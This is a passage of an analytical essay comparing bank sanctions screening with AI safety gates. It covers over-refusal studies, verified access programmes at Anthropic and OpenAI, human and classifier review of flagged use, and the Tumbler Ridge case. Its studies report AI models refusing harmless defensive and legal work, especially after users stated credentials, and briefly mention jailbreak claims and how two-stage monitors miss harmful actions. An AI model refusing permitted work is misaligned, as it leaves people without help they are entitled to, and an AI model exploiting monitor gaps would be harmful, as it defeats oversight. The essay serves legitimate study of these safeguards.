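Attack words nearly tripled the refusal rate, but they can't explain most of the refusals. Based on the published percentages, only about 118 requests contained one of the 11 words, and the models refused 36 of those. The other 255 refusals, 88% of the total, were of requests with none of these words.

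The researchers also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused request and one answered request, a statistical model that used their overall meaning identified the refused one 83% of the time. A model that used only attack words and claims of authorisation was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AI models had apparently learned to avoid whole subjects that resemble attacks, and much defensive work falls within those subjects.

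The effect of the words themselves is also uncertain. The paper calls requests with and without these words "semantically equivalent", but students wrote the requests for different purposes. Someone who writes "payload" may well want something closer to an attack.

The refusal rates for individual tasks are less reliable than they look, because the researchers found refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. One phrase was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about a suspicious file. When three of the researchers read 200 answers, they counted 35% as refusals, while the software had flagged 50%. The software's result matched theirs on 80% of the answers, so 35 of the 100 answers it flagged must have been false alarms, and it must have missed five refusals among the other 100. The false alarms probably inflated the rate for malware analysis in particular.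 If the same error rates held for all 2,390 answers, the false alarms and the misses would roughly cancel out, and the overall figure of 12.2% would be about right.

Students who claimed authorisation, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), were refused almost twice as often as the others. When the researchers rewrote these requests without the claim, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Llama refused one student who asked for a program to try default passwords on every web application on a network, for use in a competition try-out and "to train our cyber athletes". It helped once the request mentioned a "challenge" instead of a competition and gave the purpose as "to enhance our skills".

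This evidence is suggestive but comes from few cases. About 130 requests claimed authorisation, so the drop amounts to roughly 11 refusals. Campbell and colleagues don't report resending the original requests unchanged, which would have shown how many refusals disappear anyway. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a claim of authorisation, seems to be five refusals out of ten.

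All three models date from 2024, and developers have since retrained their models and put separate classifiers in front of them. Newer figures are scarce. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, but gave no rate for everyday defensive work.

### The same effect on lawyers

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (October 2026) tested the effect of a stated profession more directly. Lawyers often can't send confidential files to a commercial AI service, so some use small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The researchers gave four such models 1,000 harmless requests on subjects such as violence and illegal acts, sending each request alone and then with an introduction such as "I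 am a defense lawyer" or a statement that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court.

The introductions raised refusals by a factor of 2 to 20, except in Qwen 3, which refused only 21 of the 1,000 requests without an introduction and not many more with one. The supreme court introduction usually had a larger effect than the defence lawyer introduction.

The researchers then used 1,652 paragraphs of facts from real judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate without the supreme court introduction, then with it.

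| Model | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 18.8% → 69.0% | 12.5% → 23.4% | 25.6% → 28.5% |
| Apertus | 1.4% → 3.9% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.8% → 2.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.2% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.1% → 0.4% |

A court clerk using Llama in English would have lost help with half of the paragraphs by stating an employer. In German, the same clerk would hardly have noticed a difference, and using Gemma or Qwen would have avoided nearly all refusals. The effect is real but limited to particular models and languages.

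The study also included no unrelated profession for comparison. "I am a defense lawyer" claims some authority, but it also indicates that the conversation is about crime. If "I am a gardener" had raised refusals less, the claim of a legal role would be a more convincing cause of the increase, though the mention of crime could still explain some of it.

### Why an honest explanation can backfire

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could lead to a repair or a break-in.

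An explanation ought to help, but anyone can type one, just as anyone could write "humanitarian aid" on a bank transfer. If dishonest users claim permission more often than honest ones, the claim is evidence against the person making it:

odds of bad intent after the claim = odds before × (share of malicious users who make the claim / share of honest users who make it)

Suppose one user in 1,000 is malicious. If 6% of honest users claim to have permission, roughly the rate in the student competition, and 30% of malicious users do, the claim multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by five. Even so, only about one in 200 users who make the claim is malicious, so a gate that refuses them all would stop about 199 honest users for each malicious one.

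Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned something like this from jailbreaks, which often include a false claim such as "I'm a security researcher". They also suggest that an explanation may alert the model that the request is sensitive. They tested neither idea. The legal study gives some reason to doubt the first, because Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement about legal work than after a jailbreak that told them to ignore the usual restrictions.

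A verified access programme replaces the typed claim with evidence that is harder to fake. If 80% of honest users but only 2% of malicious ones could pass a check, the odds of bad intent among those who passed would fall to a fortieth of what they were, or about one in 40,000. The developer could then safely answer many requests that it would otherwise have to block, including much of the harmless work inside its safety margin.

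OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards. OpenAI also wants defenders to have these capabilities before attackers get them elsewhere. In February it predicted that many models good at hacking, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

### Anthropic's three tiers

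Anthropic launched its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026, at first with a single level of access. Since October it has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes in detail:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
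| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

To get Defense Access, individuals must show a physical government photo ID and describe their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. It must confirm that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its programs' keys at least every seven days, so that a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December, it can't use long-lived keys.

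Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A penetration testing firm needs one of a few public proofs, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A small firm without any of these can instead show all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
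- two testers with recognised certificates
- a contract, test report or client reference from the past year, with confidential details removed

Anthropic says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough proof. It prefers sources it can check itself, such as a public registry. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

Some uses stay prohibited in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme also leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a security engineer with the highest clearance can still trigger them by asking about toxins.

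The waiting times are targets, and actual waits have varied. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. But in the programme's first weeks, Claude blocked a researcher who writes for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is for everyday defence such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as testing whether an exploit succeeds, and includes models OpenAI trained specifically for security.

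Individuals who want Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and verify their identity. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account's owner is logging in. OpenAI asks organisations about their security work and how they plan to use the models, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

In August OpenAI published one of the few measurements of what approval changes. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models answered a set of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login or chain several exploits together:

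| Model and access | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The requests in the first row were risky by design, so the row is not evidence that OpenAI wrongly blocks 98.5% of defenders. One request asked for a tool to bypass the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, which most ordinary users have no good reason to want.

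In the second row, Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model still refused 98% of the test. Nearly all of those refusals must therefore have come from the model's own training, which changing someone's account does not affect. OpenAI had to train another model to raise the share not refused from 2% to 95%.

Blue is meant for more ordinary work, for which OpenAI published no comparable figures. OpenAI did acknowledge that its standard safeguards can block legitimate defensive work. Blue removes those safeguards, so it presumably helps with some of the requests that students made in the competition, but nobody outside the company can tell how many.

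### Blocks after approval

Approved users of both programmes still encounter refusals. Anthropic warns of "some model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work" while it refines its safeguards, but doesn't say how often they occur. OpenAI says that even clearly defensive requests may be blocked, and that users can report these blocks to its support staff.

Some of these blocks result from how accounts are set up. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator has to assign the new access to the right people before it works. If a company with Red Team Access in Anthropic's developer console exceeds its 75 seats, every workspace loses that access until the number comes down. Daybreak is off by default in OpenAI's Codex app, a programming tool, so users have to switch it on themselves.

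The choice of model matters more. By late November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Red reduces refusals on those two. OpenAI offered Red to approved individuals in August, but individuals can no longer apply for it. Passing every check therefore makes no difference to the answers an independent researcher gets from OpenAI's newest models.

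Anthropic's access tiers cover security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting within the rules. A penetration testing firm tests its clients' systems, so it has to apply again before using its access for that work. Anthropic aims to decide those applications in about a week.

### Who can't qualify

Neither company excludes students as such. A student from the defence competition could probably get Anthropic's Defense Access with a paid plan and an accepted ID. It would cover the malware analysis and incident response requests that models often refused. But the student who wanted the password-guessing program would need Red Team Access, which covers offensive tools and is open only to organisations. A university could apply, but it would need a testing team that meets the same security and evidence requirements as any other applicant's.

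Independent professionals are in a similar position, since even someone with ten years of experience and every certificate on Anthropic's list can't get Red Team Access without an organisation. The rules seem to have tightened. Under the single-level programme, Anthropic's approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), gave the applicant's account access for "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". Existing members keep their access to the older models, but penetration testing with newer ones requires the organisations-only tier.

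Other people fail to get access for reasons unrelated to their work. Anthropic doesn't accept a photocopied ID, and its programme isn't available on the free plan. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. A capable 17-year-old can't join Daybreak, and neither can an adult who has a passkey on a phone but no physical security key.

Anthropic also weighs an applicant's circumstances. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company takes "a more cautious approach" to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an organisation to share its access. These are sensible questions about risk, but a company that has done nothing wrong can still look risky by these measures, like the small foreign bank that lost its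 correspondent.

The check might leave people who can't pass it worse off than before. In the example above, the 20% of honest users who fail the check or never take it stay in the unverified group with 98% of the malicious users. The share of unverified users who are malicious therefore rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. A developer could reasonably respond by tightening the gate for everyone unverified. Neither company has announced that it does this, but the incentive grows as more professionals verify.

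A rejected applicant has little recourse. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. OpenAI sometimes offers another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. When OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual users and apologised. Those users had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

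Neither company appears to have published how many people have applied, or how many it has approved or rejected. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported in April that OpenAI was widening its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but this was the intended scale. Even a count of approvals would be little help in judging the gate without a count of rejections.

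The programmes also affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* says these capabilities should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few", and the company invites non-profits, critical infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access. The subsidy would help a charity that can't afford the model, but not a freelancer whose obstacle is that they aren't an organisation.

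### Biologists have fewer routes

Verified access in biology is newer and less open. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it promised trusted access for professional researchers whom the classifier still blocked. They can now apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. In July, before the program opened, Anthropic told applicants for its *Rare disease research grants* only that individual projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions".

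OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and independent biologists have no equivalent of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reviews the institutions' biosafety and security controls before granting access. It admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

There is a reasonable case for being stricter with biology. A company can usually patch a software flaw after someone exploits it, but there is no equivalent fix for a pathogen. An institution with a biosafety committee can also supervise its researchers, while a photo ID check only confirms who they are. Still, a toxicologist between jobs has the same knowledge and intentions as one with a laboratory, and under OpenAI's programme only the one with a laboratory has a chance of being approved.

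### Do refused users switch to open-weight models?

Users who are refused have good reason to switch to another model, but nobody seems to have measured how many do. In the student competition, Llama refused about a third as often as Claude. A lawyer who found that Llama wouldn't summarise a judgment could download Qwen and get almost no refusals. Neither Llama nor Qwen requires an ID, a security key or a two-week wait.

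Open-weight models aren't always more permissive. Llama, for example, had a 69% refusal rate on court documents. But a user who controls the model can retrain it to refuse less. Campbell and colleagues argue that this gives attackers an advantage, since they can pick any model while defenders in large organisations have to use approved commercial ones.

The strength of that argument depends on how good open-weight models are at hacking. If they are much worse than commercial models, the gate still limits attackers who switch, but if they are nearly as good, it mostly inconveniences defenders. Honest testers face the same choice, and might prefer a weaker model that always answers to a stronger one that stops halfway through a job.

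When a tester switches to a model that runs on their own computer, the developer also loses data it could use to look for misuse. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their data for this purpose.

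## Human review of flagged payments and flagged AI use

Banks mostly use people to review the payments their software flags. AI developers use more software to review much of the activity they flag, and disclose little about the people who review the rest. People who work through long queues of innocent cases tend to miss the few cases of real misuse, and a second program can check only the cases that the first one passes on.

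### What a bank analyst does with an alert

Suppose a bank's software stops a £4,000 payment to a trading company in Dubai. The analyst's screen shows the payment message, the sanctions list entry it resembles and the match score. If the bank's own customer set off the alert, the analyst can also open the account file, including a passport copy and past payments. If the Dubai company set it off, the analyst may have only a name, an address and any search results, because the company banks elsewhere.

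The analyst looks for a detail that rules out the match and, if there is one, writes down the reason and releases the payment. If nothing settles the question, the alert goes to a more senior reviewer, who may ask the other bank for more information while the payment is held. The reviewer's mistake at Halifax showed why clear instructions matter at this point.

Banks also recheck a sample of closed alerts, which catches sloppy notes but is bad at finding missed cases. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them genuine, and its analysts wrongly close three of those 10. A 5% sample of the closed alerts would include one of these mistakes about once a week, and the checker might miss it too. The share of correct decisions is no better at revealing missed cases, because an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

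### Staffing a queue of 10,000 alerts a day

Reviewing 10,000 alerts a day at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly 210 eight-hour shifts. The table shows how this total changes over the range of 5 to 20 minutes per alert that Davies Group gives as typical.

| Minutes per alert | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 833 | 104 |
| 10 | 1,667 | 208 |
| 20 | 3,333 | 417 |

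Analysts take breaks during an eight-hour day. If each spends six hours reviewing alerts, at ten minutes per alert, the bank needs about 280 analysts.

Now suppose the bank has 190 analysts who do work the full eight hours. They can clear 9,120 alerts a day, so the queue grows by 880. After 30 days it holds 26,400 alerts, and a new one waits almost three days. Managers can prevent this backlog by asking for an average of 9 minutes 7 seconds per alert instead of ten minutes. The faster pace may be harmless, but the figures for closed alerts would look equally good if the analysts had saved the time by skipping the difficult cases.

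By the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, according to a January 2023 consent order from the New York State Department of Financial Services. Coinbase had hired contractors to clear the backlog, but much of their work was poor. It reported some suspicious activity to the authorities months after first learning of it. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

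Those alerts came from monitoring for suspicious transactions, not from sanctions lists. A sanctions alert holds up the payment, so a backlog hurts innocent customers, and their complaints give the bank a reason to hurry. A monitoring alert usually concerns money that has already moved, so the customer notices nothing and a backlog gives criminals more time. Reviews of AI users' accounts are more like reviews of monitoring alerts.

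### Why people miss rare targets

Besides being hurried, reviewers miss genuine cases because people are worse at spotting something when it is rare, even if it is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When 10% did, they missed 16%, and when 1% did, they missed 30%.

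Later work has found larger effects. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and American airport screeners as well.

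*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. This is simpler than the usual explanation, that people who rarely find anything become readier to answer "nothing there". The 60 participants each did 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls, and on a quarter of the searches they were then asked whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed rare targets more often, as expected, but in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. The participants reported their own lapses, and they worked online without being told when they were wrong. If the result holds for analysts who review flags, shorter stints on the queue might help more than reminders to be vigilant.

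Adding a second reviewer does not always reduce errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate.

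If each reviewer is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is higher than p only when p is above one half. When p is 48.9%, the majority is right 48.4% of the time. A bank could instead escalate an alert if either of two reviewers is suspicious. If their errors were independent, both would miss a genuine case only 26% of the time, but the errors aren't independent when both reviewers have spent the day closing false alerts.

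*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to a visual search task, including pairing searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only training people with bursts of frequent targets and feedback helped them detect more rare ones, but it also raised false alarms.

Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on 290 users of a medical labelling app. A fifth of the unlabelled pictures showed cancerous cells, and the app mixed in pictures with known answers to give users feedback. Showing cancerous cells in half of the feedback pictures, instead of a fifth, reduced misses on the unlabelled pictures and increased false alarms.

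The researchers also asked some users how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then corrected the answers with this formula:

log-odds after correction = α × log-odds before + β

They chose α and β to fit the pictures with known answers. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, for example, a group rating of 40% becomes 67%, which is enough to flag the cell. Among users who saw cancerous cells in a fifth of their feedback pictures, yes-or-no votes from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's ratings and then the group's average cut that to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

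A bank could provide the same feedback by adding invented true matches to the queue, but this would be expensive. A bank with 10,000 alerts a day would need about 1,100 invented matches to make true matches a tenth of the queue, and reviewing them would take another 23 shifts a day.

### How far an alert resembles a suitcase

Volunteers missed 30% of tools when searching pictures, but this doesn't show that bank analysts miss 30% of genuine matches, because reviewing an alert is a different task. The software has already found the possible target and put the two names side by side. The analyst has minutes instead of seconds, often follows a checklist, and may have a birth date that confirms or rules out the match.

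But the effect extends beyond visual search. *You shall not pass* reports that people comparing faces with identity documents made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when the rarer kind made up 20% of the total. That task is closer to comparing a customer with a list entry. In a simulated office job where people handled 300 emails, cyberattacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%. The effect probably influences analysts too, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

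Better name matching could therefore help analysts more than the drop in the share of false alerts suggests. In the opening example of a million payments, the improved matcher reduced that share only from 99.9% to 98.8%, but genuine cases went from one in about 1,100 alerts to one in 81. The queue also shrank from about 210 shifts of work to 17, so the bank could spend more time on each alert and still save money.

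### Who reads flagged AI conversations

OpenAI describes its process in more detail than most banks do. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then read them alongside surrounding messages and patterns over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation. They contact the police if they see an imminent and credible risk to others.

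OpenAI doesn't say how many reviewers it has, how many flags there are or how long a review takes. In August 2025 it referred to "a small team" in a statement that Al-Sibai quotes in Futurism. OpenAI also leaves unclear how much of the flagged content people see. In the April description, staff assess whatever the systems flag, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), updated a week later, says only that the team "may review" flagged content.

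Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts from January to June 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million from July to December 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026), and 11.4 million from January to June 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

People can't have carefully reviewed most of those 11.4 million bans. At about 63,000 bans a day, spending ten minutes on each would take about 1,300 eight-hour shifts daily, and even one minute on each would take 130. Software must be making most of the decisions, or people must be making them in large batches. That could be reasonable if most of the accounts were bulk sign-ups or came from unsupported countries, which software can identify fairly well. The totals don't show how many belonged to ordinary users.

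An appeal is a banned user's main chance of reaching a person. Anthropic tells users to log in to the banned account and fill out a form so that its safeguards team can investigate. It promises to reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service and says it may reassess the decision.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. About 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, about 3.3% of appeals succeeded, and around one ban in 850 was reversed. This rate probably understates how often real people are wrongly banned. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts won't appeal, so those bans lower the rate, and many innocent users will open an account with another company instead of appealing. Reviewers who reject 97% of appeals also face a low-prevalence problem, which makes them more likely to miss the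 valid ones.

Appeals are few enough for people to read. Reading 52,000 appeals over six months, at ten minutes each, would take about six shifts a day. If users appealed the 2026 bans at the same rate, the work would rise to about 47 shifts a day.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over violent content, and the company's staff reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account for breaking the rules. OpenAI did not contact the police because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

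In February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and a teacher at the local school, and then herself. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier flag and ban. About a dozen employees had debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by The Standard. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* adds that some of them wanted to contact the police and that the company's leaders decided against it. The law firm represents victims and their families, but it attributes both claims to the same reporting.

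*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed in September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that the head of that team took part in the decision, and denies that public relations played any role. *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

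By either account, the system flagged the right user and people read the conversations. If there was a failure, it came from where OpenAI had set its second threshold, and a better classifier or a less tired reviewer would not have prevented it.

Lowering that threshold leads to more reports about harmless people, which is easy to forget after an attack. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content, and five of them would go on to attack someone. If it reports all 10,000, one report in 2,000 concerns a future attacker, and thousands of people who wrote grim fiction or vented their anger may get a visit from the police. If a stricter test picks out 200 users, including two of the five, one report in 100 concerns a future attacker, but the company doesn't report the other three.

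OpenAI has since loosened its test, so a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for staff to refer the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered the account today. That is good evidence that the new criteria would catch this case, but the letter doesn't include an estimate of how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer to the police. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

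The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI discovered the account only after her name became public.

A bank that finds a true sanctions match must report it. OpenAI set its own threshold for telling the police and applied it in private. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that this is the basic problem, because the only people examining the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". A legal duty to report would move the decision outside the company, though someone would still have to choose a threshold.

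### Users who approve 97% of requests

Some AI gates leave the review to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and called the problem approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

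A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. The same article contains better signs of fatigue. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to object when a decision seems worth their time, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

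Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

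The gap is too large to be explained easily by either the testers' situation or Anthropic's interest in the result. The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the classifier doing better. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only six that it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have meant asking the user every time.

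Since August, Anthropic has made the classifier the default for most individual and team users, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves. That is sensible advice, and people are more likely to follow it for a few important requests than for hundreds of routine ones.

### When a second classifier does the review

Anthropic also uses machine review for conversations. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a gate against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like the Federal Reserve's cascade and Fable 5's cybersecurity gate, it works in two stages. The first stage is a probe that uses little compute. If the probe finds something suspicious, it sends the exchange to a stronger classifier instead of refusing the request. The stronger classifier reads both sides of the conversation and makes the decision. Unlike a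 bank's reviewer, it is fast enough to decide while the user waits.

The two stages let the first one be jumpy. If the first stage flags a share f₁ of harmless cases and the second confirms a share f₂ of those, the user sees a false positive rate of only f₁ × f₂. Misses go the other way, because a harmful case has to be caught twice:

combined miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

The classifier that approves commands in Claude Code also has two stages, and Anthropic published error rates for each. The first stage flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, and the second reduced that to 0.4%, clearing about 95% of the false alarms. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%, because it released about one in nine of the actions that the first had correctly flagged. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample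 is small, but the second stage could not have lowered the miss rate, since it can only release actions that the first stage flagged.

For the weapons gate, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, against 0.38% for the previous system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the 0.05% a flag rate from "shadow deployment", in which the classifiers run on real traffic without blocking anything. It therefore counts every exchange the gate would have stopped, harmful or not. Harmful requests are so rare that the flag rate is probably almost the same as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The figure covers only weapons, a much narrower subject than the biology and cybersecurity that Fable 5's gate covers, so it is weak evidence of how often that gate blocks a biologist.

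The new gate was also harder to bypass. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The gate adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with almost 24% for its predecessor.

In an earlier version of the system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage, or 100,000 of every million exchanges. At ten minutes per exchange, people would need more than 2,000 eight-hour shifts to review them all, which no bank could afford. The final system would block about 500 exchanges per million, which people could review in about ten shifts. Anthropic would then at least know how many of the blocks were wrong.

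The exchanges that the first stage lets through are the harder problem. In that earlier version, they made up about 90% of the traffic and never reached the stronger classifier. Staff could read a random sample of 1,000 of them in 21 shifts. But if one in 100,000 were harmful, about 99 out of 100 such samples would contain no harmful exchanges. In the remaining sample, staff would have to notice a target far rarer than the tools that volunteers missed 30% of the time.
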